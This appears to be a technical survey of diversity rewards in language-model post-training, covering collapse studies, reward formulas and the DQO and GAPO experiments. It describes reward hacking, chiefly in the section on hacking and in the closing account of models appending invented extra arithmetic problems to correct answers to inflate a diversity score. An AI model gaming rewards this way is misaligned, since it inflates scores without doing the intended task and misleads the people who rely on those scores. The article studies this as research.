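# Behavioural signatures left by diversity rewards in language models

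## Collapse, diversity rewards and what would count as a trace of them

A diversity reward is a training signal that scores a language model's answer higher when it differs from the model's other answers. Most of the published methods date from 2025 and 2026. Researchers developed them because the usual assistant training tends to leave a model with a few stock replies to questions that have many good answers. Such a reward usually increases measured variety, but it is harder to say what the extra variety consists of. The model might recover something like the spread of answers it had before assistant training. It might also pick up new habits, such as a different favourite answer, varied filler around the same core, or oddness for its own sake. Telling these outcomes apart takes some knowledge of how a model arrives at an answer and how training changes the probability of each answer.

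### Sampling and post-training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network scores every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a program uses those probabilities to draw one token at random. The program adds that token to the text and the process repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to many answers, some far more often than others.

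A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1, the split becomes roughly 99 to 1 at temperature 0.5 and 75 to 25 at temperature 2. Temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, so the most likely next token is the same at every setting.

A base model, the product of the first and largest stage of training, has learned only to continue text. Post-training is the training that follows, using demonstrations, preferences or rewards. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, describe three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce target answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model on human preferences to score answers, then trains the language model to score well. Direct preference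 optimisation (DPO) trains the language model without a reward model, directly on preference pairs, each a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt. In arithmetic or programming, an automatic checker can score answers in place of a reward model. The quality reward is the score for how good or correct a single answer is, whatever its source.

RLHF and DPO share an objective: earn a high average reward while staying close to the base model. Dierking and colleagues give the form of the ideal solution, in which $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer and $r$ its reward:

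$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(\beta\, r(x,y))$$

Each answer's new probability is its old one multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, at a rate $\beta$ that is larger when the pull back towards the base model is weaker. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher. The higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 10$, and about 148 times as likely when $\beta = 50$. A slight majority preference among the people who labelled the data can therefore be enough to concentrate the model's answers, even if the reward is not badly wrong.

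### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Many of the experiments with diversity rewards use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from the DeepSeekMath project. For each prompt the trainer samples a group of answers, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average. *OR Else* (2026) writes the result, called the advantage, as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\max(\text{std}(r),\, \delta)}$$

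where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, std is the standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The textbook rule in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* then applies: a positive value makes the answer likelier in future, a negative one makes it rarer.

Imagine four answers to "Write a metaphor about time". Three compare time to a river and score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The fourth compares it to a candle and scores 0.6. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.122, so the advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The candle becomes rarer. (Some programs compute the standard deviation by dividing by three instead of four, which shrinks the advantages to +1.41, 0, −0.71 and −0.71 without changing any sign.)

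If the trainer now adds 0.4 to the reward for the answer that differs from the rest, the totals become 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 1.0, and the advantages become +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 and +1.26. The candle metaphor now gets the strongest upward push in the group, although it is no better than before.

When all the sampled solutions are equally good, a diversity reward of almost any size determines the whole update. Without one, if four solutions to a sum are all correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Adding a bonus of just 0.01 to one of them before the division raises its advantage to +1.73, the same as a bonus of 1 would, so long as $\delta$ is small enough. Easy questions, where the model already does well, are therefore a natural place to look for the effects of a diversity reward.

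### What collapse looks like

Collapse occurs when a trained model's answers concentrate on a few of the many acceptable ones. In the best-known demonstration, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended questions. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and measured how similar the answers to the same question were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. When they doubled the temperature to 2.0, with a rule excluding very unlikely tokens, 61.2% of pairs still exceeded 0.8. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers seemed to fall into two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers.

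Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models and labelled what each of 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, so one dominant image with a long tail describes the data better than two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. More damagingly, they found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still passed the 0.8 similarity threshold, because they answered the same prompt in a similar style. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than the headline number suggests. The same caution applies when an embedding score rises after diversity training.

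Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting alone raises measured diversity. This fits Dierking and colleagues' distinction between a narrow default, which users can override, and a lost ability to give other answers on request. In their experiments, training a model towards one side of a cultural value caused both problems, and the model increasingly failed even to recognise which answer matched the opposing side. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit for stories. Asking for several varied stories at once increased diversity, but instruction-tuned models remained less diverse than their base models.

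Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) present a serious challenge to this view in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They counted only answers above a quality threshold and found that preference-tuned models produced more semantic diversity than base models, because the tuned models wrote more answers that met the threshold. A base model's variety includes many poor answers, which a diversity reward should not restore.

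### Tracing the loss through Olmo 3

Most studies compare a finished model with its base, which cannot show which stage of training narrowed the model's outputs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could separate the stages in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* because the developers of Olmo 3 released the model as it stood after each one. The study covered 13 versions, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from summaries and code to stories and contested moral questions, with 16 answers per prompt.

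The versions belong to three training lines. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked examples of reasoning, all written by two other models, and then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. Instruct went through the same three types of training, but its demonstrations came from a broader set of sources. RL-Zero applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues used four measures of diversity. The first counts distinct word sequences, adjusted for length. The second averages the distance between embeddings. The third uses a classifier to judge whether answers imply or contradict one another. The fourth, the Vendi score, estimates how many effectively different answers a set contains. It uses the same embeddings as the distance measure, so agreement between those two is not independent confirmation. The table shows the change in the distance measure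 as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over all tasks.

| Training line | Demonstrations | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | the only stage | 93% |

The same sequence of methods reduced diversity at different stages in Think and Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data: two teachers with similar habits narrowed Think immediately, while Instruct still had variety left for DPO to remove. Both lines finished at about the same level, so data seems to affect when diversity is lost and how steeply more than how much remains at the end. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because Instruct's fine-tuning began from the already narrowed Think model and recovered a median 40% of the lost diversity.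 Its −38 therefore reflects both the new data and the retraining of a collapsed model.

RL-Zero kept nearly all of its diversity, partly because training had changed it so little. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, while Think solved 93%.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Among correct answers alone, the share of the narrowing that remained was 57% to 64% in mathematics, over 80% on a test of following formatting instructions, and less than 10% on one of the programming tests. The narrowing also makes majority voting less useful. On GSM8K, taking a majority vote over 16 answers gained the base model 24 percentage points but gained Think only 0.4, because Think's 16 answers were nearly identical.

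Word-level measures did not detect most of this. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This appears to conflict with Shypula and colleagues' finding that preference tuning narrows form and preserves content. Different tasks and the quality filter probably explain part of the disagreement, but may not explain all of it.

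Karouzos and colleagues also switched off Think's written reasoning to test whether reasoning before answering was reducing diversity. They conclude that it was not, and that the collapse is in the model's weights. Their per-task figures support this for mathematics and code but less well for summaries. On one summarisation task, diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got much worse, so the added diversity may again come from failed outputs.

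### Three ways to pay for difference

Set-level diversity rewards score a group of answers to one prompt by how far they spread out. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a set-level method named DQO, which embeds the answers and rewards them for the size of the space they span together. An answer's reward therefore depends on the other answers in its group. An answer with a candle metaphor gets a high reward if three others use river metaphors, but a low one if they also use candle metaphors. Other set-level methods use a classifier to sort the answers into semantic clusters, which are groups that share a meaning, and give higher rewards to answers in small clusters.

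Diverse-preference optimisation, which Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how DPO's training pairs are selected. Ordinary DPO uses the better answer as the preferred one. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the variant instead uses the most diverse of the high-scoring candidates. The model learns to favour good but unusual answers from these pairs, without a diversity score in the update itself.

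Novelty bonuses reward an answer for being unlikely under the model or unlike the model's earlier answers. They are common in mathematics, where they are meant to help a model find solution methods it would otherwise rarely try. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on sampling diversity, mentions both rewards for rare outcomes and count-based exploration, in which the reward for an outcome falls as it recurs. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) sorts methods for rewarding novelty in mathematics by whether they measure likelihood, distance between embeddings, or token overlap. A solution can be unusual by any of these measures and still use the standard method.

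### Four tests for a signature

A signature is a pattern that recurs in a model's outputs across prompts and shows how its developers trained it. The pattern should pass four tests before it counts as a signature of a diversity reward.

A trace of a diversity reward should appear in the diversity-trained model and be absent from its quality-only twin, the same starting model given the same training without the diversity reward. Comparing with the base model is not enough, because diversity can also rise in training without such a reward. Olmo's Think line became slightly more varied during reinforcement learning, and Instruct recovered diversity on GSM8K during DPO equal to 21% of the base model's level, though neither stage included a diversity reward as Karouzos and colleagues describe it. One twin may not be enough either, because two runs of identical training can end up favouring different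 outputs by chance.

A trace should recur across unrelated prompts. A model that now compares time to a pickpocket shows a change on only one prompt, but the change is more general if the model also compares love, ambition and the Internet to criminals.

Raising the twin's sampling temperature should not produce the trace. Rare words and loose logic fail this test because almost any model drifts towards them at high temperature. A new most likely opening word passes, since changing the temperature cannot alter which token is most likely. If the proposed trace is simply more variety, the size of the effect matters. Between temperatures 0.6 and 1.0, the embedding diversity of Olmo's base model differed by only 11%, much less than the 62% that Think lost from training on its demonstrations.

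Finally, a reader should be able to see a trace without knowing what the reward encouraged. If researchers train a model to spread its answers out in an embedding space and then measure spread in that same space, a higher number confirms that the training worked, but not that anyone reading the answers would notice.

### Hacking, side effects and success

A regularity can pass all four tests and still be good, bad or indifferent. The bad case is reward hacking, in which the model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) explains that diversity rewards are prone to this because correct answers to a hard problem are scarce, while different answers are easy to produce. The paper caps the diversity reward and adds a quality gate, which gives the reward only to answers above a quality threshold,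 in this case only to correct ones. The gate can still fail if its check is too narrow. If the check covers only the final number, a correct sum followed by a paragraph of unrelated text would pass, and the unrelated text would look like diversity. Chen and colleagues encountered reward hacking when they scored reasoning tasks by outcome alone, and used a reward model instead.

A side effect is a change that the reward was not meant to produce and that does not help the model earn it, such as a slight shift in average length. Whether it is harmless depends on the task. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that variation has no fixed value, because readers welcome it in brainstorming but treat it as an error in answers to a question about the capital of France, where only the wording can safely vary. A habit of unusual phrasing carried over from story training would be harmless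 in answering that question as long as the answer remained Paris.

A model can also be recognisable because it does what the reward intended. Suppose a quality-only twin, asked to roll a die, answers "four" most of the time, while the diversity-trained model gives each face about a sixth of the time and does equally well with coins and playing cards. This evenness would be correct behaviour, and it would also pass all four tests.

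## What different diversity rewards pay for

Some diversity rewards push a model towards an even spread of answers, which is right for simulating rolls of a fair die. Others reach their maximum with only two answers, as long as the two are far apart, and still others are highest for an answer that almost never occurs. Training on each reward should therefore produce a different pattern in the model's outputs.

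### Five measures of difference

Average pairwise distance compares an answer's embedding with every other embedding in the group. The usual choice is cosine distance, which is 0 for two vectors that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular vectors and 2 for opposite ones. If the embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_n$ all have length 1, answer $i$ scores

$$D_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} (1 - v_i \cdot v_j)$$

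Nearest-neighbour distance scores an answer by its smallest distance to any other answer in the group, instead of its average distance, so one exact copy reduces the score to zero.

The determinant scores the group as a whole. Chen and colleagues put the dot product of every pair of embeddings into a matrix $L$, whose determinant is the square of the volume that the embeddings span. If one embedding is a linear combination of the others, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so they add the identity matrix $I$ and use $\log \det(L+I)$. An answer's credit is the amount by which this value falls when the trainer removes the answer from the group.

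DARLING, the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), multiplies each answer's quality reward by the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning (those in other semantic clusters). In the paper's example of four jokes about programming, two play on the double meaning of "bug". Each "bug" joke has a share of 2/3, because two of the three other jokes differ from it, and each of the remaining jokes has a share of 1.

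Inverse frequency is 1 divided by the share of the group that gives the same answer. In a group of 32, an answer that appears once scores 32 and an answer that makes up half the group scores 2. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) uses a related weighting for problem solving, in which correct solutions get larger updates if their strategy is rare in the group.

Four vectors of length 1 are enough to show how much these measures differ. For the last two columns of the table, we assume that the classifier treats only identical vectors as having the same meaning.

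| Arrangement of four answers | Average distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | det(L+I) | Share in other clusters | Inverse frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs, pointing opposite ways | 4/3 | 0 | 5 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Evenly spread, like the corners of a tetrahedron | 4/3 | 4/3 | 12.7 | 1 | 4 |
| All perpendicular | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

In the opposite pairs, two of the six distances are 0 and four are 2, so the average is 4/3. In the tetrahedron, every distance is 4/3. The averages match because the average for four such vectors is $4/3 - |v_1+v_2+v_3+v_4|^2/12$, which reaches its maximum whenever the vectors sum to zero. Average distance therefore gives the same score to two answers that each appear twice as to four different answers, and a lower score to the perpendicular arrangement.

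Each determinant is the product of $1 + \lambda$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $L$. The eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0, 0 for the pairs, giving $5 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 = 5$; 4/3 three times and 0 once for the tetrahedron, giving $(7/3)^3 \approx 12.7$; and 1 four times for the perpendicular vectors, giving $2^4 = 16$. Two pairs of identical vectors, with the pairs at right angles to each other, would score 9. The determinant counts opposite vectors as copies, but this probably matters little in practice, because embeddings of answers to the same prompt tend to be similar rather than opposite.

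A model trained to maximise the average distance between answers could learn to give two stock answers instead of one. Chen and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained a model to recommend cities. Rewarding nearest-neighbour distance should remove close copies, but it also gives a high reward to an odd answer unlike any other in the group. The determinant favours variation in many independent directions, but the embedding may register differences in tone, format or irrelevant material as readily as differences in ideas.

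With a cluster-share reward, making two answers more different doesn't raise the reward once the classifier judges them different. A model could keep one template and change only the word that decides the cluster, for example by writing the same poem about a river, a candle and a train. An inverse-frequency reward should produce a long tail of answers that each appear once or twice.

### Separately sampled answers cannot coordinate

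A model can't aim for four perpendicular answers, as the table seems to suggest it should, because the trainer samples each answer separately from the same probabilities and the model has no access to the others while writing. Even a model with four equally likely answers produces four different ones in only 24 of the 256 possible draws, or 9.4%.

Chen and colleagues' formula for the ideal result gives each whole group of answers a probability that grows with its determinant. Answers can follow this rule exactly only if they are coordinated. Numbered roles or a single list of answers can provide that coordination, but with ordinary sampling the model can only change how likely each answer is.

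*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) avoids word-level and embedding measures as rewards because a model can hack them. It rewards an even spread of genres, styles and tones, so a group of 12 stories across four genres should contain three of each. A model that picks the four genres with equal probability would hit that target in only 2.2% of groups. In the other groups, a reward for exact counts would correct imbalances that are due only to chance.

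In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) analysed a related reward that scores a whole group of samples by its distance from a target distribution. They proved that for some targets this reward favours a model that never gives the rarest options over one that samples the target perfectly. If an option should appear less than once per group, omitting it loses less reward on average than sampling it at the target rate. A reward meant to increase coverage could therefore eliminate rare answers.

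The trainer also cannot reward an answer that never appears. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to solve mathematics problems in five languages, but the starting model wrote nearly everything in English. They first trained it on demonstrations so that all five languages could appear in its answers. The answers a model comes to favour after diversity training are therefore likely to be ones it already gave occasionally, although a habit learned on one prompt can carry over to others.

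### Where the probabilities settle

Suppose the model gives meaning $i$ with probability $p_i$ and answers with that meaning have quality $r_i$. On average, a share $1-p_i$ of the other answers in the group will mean something else. Multiplying quality by cluster share therefore gives an expected reward of

$$r_i(1-p_i)$$

If all the answers are equally good, the rarer ones get a higher reward, so training makes them more common and their advantage shrinks. The process stops when every answer gets the same reward, which requires a uniform distribution, with every $p_i$ equal, however uneven the model was at the start.

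When quality differs, the rewards still have to equalise. Writing $c$ for their common value,

$$p_i = 1 - \frac{c}{r_i}, \qquad c = \frac{n-1}{\sum_j 1/r_j}$$

For three answers with qualities 1, 1 and 0.8, $c = 2/3.25 \approx 0.615$ and the probabilities are about 38%, 38% and 23%. Training on quality alone would eventually eliminate the third answer.

A sufficiently weak answer disappears under the diversity reward too, because the reward multiplies the diversity score by quality. If two answers of quality 1 split the probability evenly, each earns 0.5, so a third answer with quality below 0.5 loses out even when it is rare enough to get the full diversity score. With ten answers of quality 1, an eleventh would need a quality above 0.9. The minimum quality a new answer needs therefore rises with the number of good answers.

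Inverse frequency preserves weaker answers better than cluster share does. Multiplying it by quality gives $r_i/p_i$, which is equal across answers when each answer's probability is proportional to its quality. The same three answers would settle at about 36%, 36% and 29%. If the third answer had a quality of 0.4, it would still appear a sixth of the time, whereas the cluster reward would remove it. A tail of mediocre answers is therefore a more plausible sign of inverse frequency than of cluster share.

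These calculations assume that the model can reach any set of probabilities, that groups are large enough to estimate frequencies well, and that training does not penalise the model for moving away from the starting model. They also assume that the trainer credits each answer only with its own reward. GRPO does not quite do this, because under a diversity reward each answer also shifts the group average that GRPO subtracts.

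*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the distance bonus has no effect in a group of two. Both answers are equally far from each other, so they receive the same bonus, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the average. Larger groups restore part of the effect. For the example with qualities 1, 1 and 0.8, the paper's formula puts the balance point at about 42%, 42% and 15% in groups of four, and 40%, 40% and 21% in groups of eight. When all the answers are equally good, the even spread remains the balance point in any group larger than two.

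A test of these predictions used a model with 9 billion parameters that had to pick one of four letters, so its probabilities could be read directly. The letters had qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the trainer added a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. Crediting each answer only with its own reward was predicted to give the letters probabilities of 75%, 25%, 0% and 0%. In groups of four, training produced 75.0%, 24.8%, 0.2% and 0%. GRPO with the same group size was predicted to put 87.5% on the best letter, and the result was 87.8%.

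This is unusually precise support for the balance-point argument, but only for a choice among four known options. Free text has no such list, and researchers cannot read off the probability of every possible meaning. The main warning also applies to free text, where a model trained with a diversity reward can still collapse. When Gao and colleagues trained on open-ended prompts with a reward of quality multiplied by distance, using GRPO and groups of two, the number of distinct answers in ten samples fell from 4.33 to 2.65. When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the trained model answered 23 in seven of ten samples.

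### Choosing evenly from a list

Researchers at Amazon ran a fairly direct test of the uniform prediction. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, introduced GAPO (group-aware policy optimisation), a version of GRPO whose reward depends on the whole group. Each training prompt listed 4 to 12 items and asked the model to choose one. If the list has $N$ items and the chosen item makes up a share $f_i$ of the group's valid answers, the reward is

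$$R_i = 1 - \left(f_i - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

An answer that is not on the list gets −1. With eight items, a choice that makes up half the group gets 0.625, and one that appears once among 32 valid answers gets 1.09. Kulkarni and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, this reward steadily reduces the squared distance between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution.

The set-up matches the assumptions well because every listed item is equally valid, each group contained 32 answers, and Anschel and colleagues did not penalise the model for diverging from its starting version. They trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on lists of animals, emotions, numbers and other everyday categories. Some prompts asked the model to give each item an equal chance, while others just asked it to pick one.

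The test used ten new lists of eight items, such as planets, books and musical instruments, and each model selected an item from each list 100 times. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measured how uneven the selections were. It is 0 for a perfectly even spread and about 0.50 for a model that always picks the same item. The test also included ten open questions, such as "Name one city", each asked 500 times.

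| Model | Unevenness before | Unevenness after | Different answers in 500 before | Different answers in 500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.09 | 29 | 112 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.43 | 0.06 | 24 | 147 |

Before training, the larger model named the same planet all 100 times. After training, its most common planet made up 22% of answers, compared with 12.5% for an even split. Chance explains only part of that gap, since a perfectly even sampler would score about 0.01 on 100 draws and the trained model averaged 0.06. On the list of languages, one option still made up 32% of answers. The model moved most of the way to the predicted balance point but still slightly favoured some options.

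Anschel and colleagues compared the trained models with their starting points and did not train a matching model on quality alone. This matters little for the lists, where all valid choices have the same quality and only the frequency term separates them. They also tried supervised training with every list item as an equally good target. This reduced the 7B model's unevenness to 0.19, but the model then gave only 3 different answers in 500 to the open questions. Training on the lists is therefore not enough to explain the rise to 112.

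The open-question results are more surprising because the reward never covered such questions. However, they don't show that the new answers are evenly spread. Five hundred even draws from about 150 cities would produce roughly 147 different cities, but uneven draws from a much longer list could produce the same number.

The 32B model's creative writing also became more varied, with the average embedding distance between its outputs rising from 0.20 to 0.41 across eight short writing tasks. Raising the original model's temperature did not produce the same gain. Over five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.3, the trained model wrote more varied text than the original at similar accuracy in mathematics.

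The printed samples are less impressive than the averages. All ten of the original model's haikus are about cherry blossoms. After training, only three of ten are, with others about autumn leaves, moonlight and morning dew. But some form of the word "whisper" appears in all twenty poems, so the reward changed their subjects more than their style. One dialogue from the trained model opens with the garbled line "Did you how was your day?", which looks like an old stock opening with a new ending attached, though one example is weak evidence.

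On a sample of 200 GSM8K arithmetic problems, the 32B model's score fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict answer matching but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under more flexible matching. The trained model may have become less consistent about answer format without getting worse at arithmetic.

### When an even spread is unnatural

Anschel and colleagues acknowledge that their reward assumes all valid answers are equally good. Even when answers are equally good, people rarely choose them equally often. Surveys are the clearest case because they record the human proportions. Gao and colleagues used survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, which includes the distribution of answers in many countries, and asked a model to reply as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. A model that split its replies evenly between the options would be diverse but would misrepresent most populations.

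They therefore built the human proportions into the reward, rewarding answers more if the population gives them often and less if the group repeats them. The untrained model's squared error was 0.197. Ordinary GRPO with groups of two raised it to 0.491 because the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and groups of eight reduced the untrained model's error only slightly, to 0.179. A corrected version, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, reached 0.077 with groups of eight. A model can therefore learn an uneven target, but the update rule matters as much as the reward.

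Making a model more accurate can make its answers less varied. Arabi and colleagues asked a small model to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. A reward for even spread would pull this towards 50%, which is still a hundred times the correct value. Arabi and colleagues instead rewarded an answer when it appeared less often among the other samples than the prompt specifies, which brought the probability down to 4.1%.

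On opinion questions and draws from an urn of coloured balls, the same method removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond what chance would produce. When Arabi and colleagues deleted the stated percentages, so that the model had to infer them from the respondent's country or the balls in the urn, training still removed 56% to 69% of this error. A model can evidently learn some naturally uneven distributions without being given the percentages each time. The method also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2.1 points.

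Most creative prompts have no recorded proportions to aim for, so the designer's categories determine what counts as an even spread. Suppose a model's metaphors use only rivers, streams and candles. If the classifier separates "river" from "stream", a cluster reward would settle at a third each, and two-thirds of the metaphors would be about water. If the classifier merges them, half would be. A reward for equal numbers of horror, romance and comedy stories likewise fixes a mix that no population of writers or readers chose. If a model gives equal shares to categories that people use unequally, and does so across unrelated prompts, that would be a good candidate for a signature of this kind of training.

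## Rewarding spread in meaning: city tips and school arithmetic (DQO)

DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization) rewards answers for spreading out in an embedding space, so unlike a reward for equal shares, it doesn't need a list of options or a set of categories to count. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first described the method in *Enhancing Diversity in Large Language Models via Determinantal Point Processes*, and Chen and colleagues published a longer version at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Besides the usual scores, they printed the cities their models recommended and two examples of training gone wrong, which show what some of the extra diversity was.

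### The credit for a single answer

For each prompt the model writes four answers. A small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeds them. With the determinant credit included, the reward for answer $i$ is

$$r_i + \alpha \log\frac{\det(L+I)}{\det(L_{-i}+I)}$$

where $r_i$ is its quality reward, $L_{-i}$ is the similarity matrix without answer $i$, and $\alpha$ is the weight on diversity, which is 1 in the main experiments.

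The credit has a narrow range. If all four answers are copies, removing one lowers the determinant from 5 to 4, and each answer gets log 1.25, or 0.22. If all four are perpendicular, removing one lowers it from 16 to 8, and each gets log 2, or 0.69, the most any answer can get. Chen and colleagues divide the quality reward by the highest value they observed, to put it on a similar scale. With $\alpha = 1$, a completely different answer therefore gets 0.47 more than a copy, about the same gain as raising quality by half of the highest observed value. This lets a different answer score higher overall despite being somewhat worse, but it should still score lower if it is nonsense.

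Chen and colleagues trained small models. For the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with GRPO. They trained Meta's Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, on the other three tasks: following instructions from the Dolly collection, summarising news articles, and writing three- or four-sentence stories around given keywords. For these tasks they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of the group's average. A reward model, also with 1 billion parameters, scored quality in all four tasks. The comparison models were trained the same way but rewarded only for quality.

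### Budapest instead of Tokyo

The city experiment used one prompt, which asked for a city to visit and a reason. Chen and colleagues drew 100 answers at temperature 1 from each of three models. One was trained with ordinary GRPO, one with a version of DQO that used the average pairwise distance in place of the determinant, and one with standard DQO.

| Training | Cities recommended in 100 answers | Effective number of cities |
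|---|---|---|
| GRPO, quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| DQO, pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 2.6 |
| DQO, determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 3.4 |

The effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. It equals 4 for an even split among four cities, and cities that appear once add very little to it. The determinant model named eleven cities, but its squared shares add up to 0.293, which gives an effective number of 3.4. With 100 draws, the sampling error is roughly 0.2 for the pairwise model and 0.4 for the determinant model, so the gap between the two models' effective numbers is about two standard errors. Both numbers are far above that of the quality-only twin.

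Chen and colleagues attribute the pairwise result to the two-cluster weakness of average distance. Two cities, New Orleans and Asheville, did take 85% of the answers. But both are in the southern United States, and most people would consider them more alike than New Orleans and Budapest, yet the same model recommended Budapest only 8 times. Perhaps the embedding model places New Orleans and Asheville further apart than a traveller would, or the reasons given for visiting them differ sharply. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require the distances between the answers.

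The determinant model is also less varied than its reward would allow. In groups of four answers, the size used in the main experiments, it would give 2.6 different cities on average, compared with 2.3 for the pairwise model. Splitting its answers evenly among the same eleven cities would raise its average to 3.5. The reward model may have scored Budapest highly, or training may have ended before the shares levelled out. The embedding also covers the reason given for each city, so two recommendations of Budapest, one for its baths and one for its architecture, still receive some diversity reward.

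The new favourites might serve as a signature, because raising the twin's sampling temperature would not turn Tokyo from its first choice into one of its rarest. But the 97-to-1 drop makes the comparison with the twin look stronger than it is, because Chen and colleagues report only one set of counts for each method and none for the untrained model. If the untrained model already favoured Budapest, then GRPO created the preference for Tokyo and DQO only avoided it. The two forms of DQO also settled on different favourites, so even if the training did cause a new favourite, which city it is may depend on the details of the reward or on chance.

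The training would be easier to recognise if it produced the same habit across different topics. Asheville, Chiang Mai, Krakow and Kanazawa are respectable destinations one step away from the obvious ones. If the model also recommended novels and desserts one step away from the obvious, that would be a recurring pattern, but one travel prompt can't establish it. No one who received a single recommendation of Budapest would find it strange.

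### A correct answer, then another problem

Chen and colleagues encountered reward hacking on GSM8K, using an outcome reward that checked only the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then keep writing. In one problem, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than her silver coins, and the model must find the total. It correctly answers 110, then introduces a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and begins to solve it.

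This reward doesn't penalise the extra problem, and a rough calculation suggests how much the problem can raise the diversity credit. Suppose an embedding averages the two halves of a text. Four identical solutions get a diversity credit of 0.22 each. If a different unrelated problem follows each solution and takes up half the text, the similarity between any two answers falls to 0.5 and the credit rises to 0.56. That increase is over 70% of the available range, although the solutions are still identical.

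Easy problems make this worse. A model that solves 77% of problems will get all four answers right in at least a third of its groups, and in those groups the diversity term alone determines the update. A small model will find it hard to compute Gretchen's coins a second way, and doing so may hardly change the embedding, but starting a new exercise is easy.

The padding probably stems partly from pretraining, where the model saw many pages on which one exercise follows another. A checker that ignores everything after the answer also doesn't penalize the model for continuing. Chen and colleagues don't report how often an otherwise identical model trained only on outcomes would pad its answers in the same way. Their explanation, that the diversity term encouraged the padding, fits the incentives well, but we can't tell from the printed example whether training created the habit or strengthened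 an existing one.

They then tried to discourage irrelevant text by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the answer. An answer that strayed into powers of 5 would then receive a smaller diversity reward. The model switched to padding that resembled the prompt. When asked how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to over five days, it correctly answered 5, then made up and answered a problem about how long Bobby must walk his dog. The new problem repeated Bobby's name, the minutes and the instruction to think step by step.

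This repair failed because similarity to the prompt measures topic, and a second story about Bobby is on topic. The checker also has a weakness. The answer contains two marked results, first 5 and then 14, so it can only have earned the outcome reward if the checker accepted the 5 and ignored the 14. Reading the last marked result instead would have blocked this trick, but the model could still have put its padding before the answer or repeated the correct result at the end.

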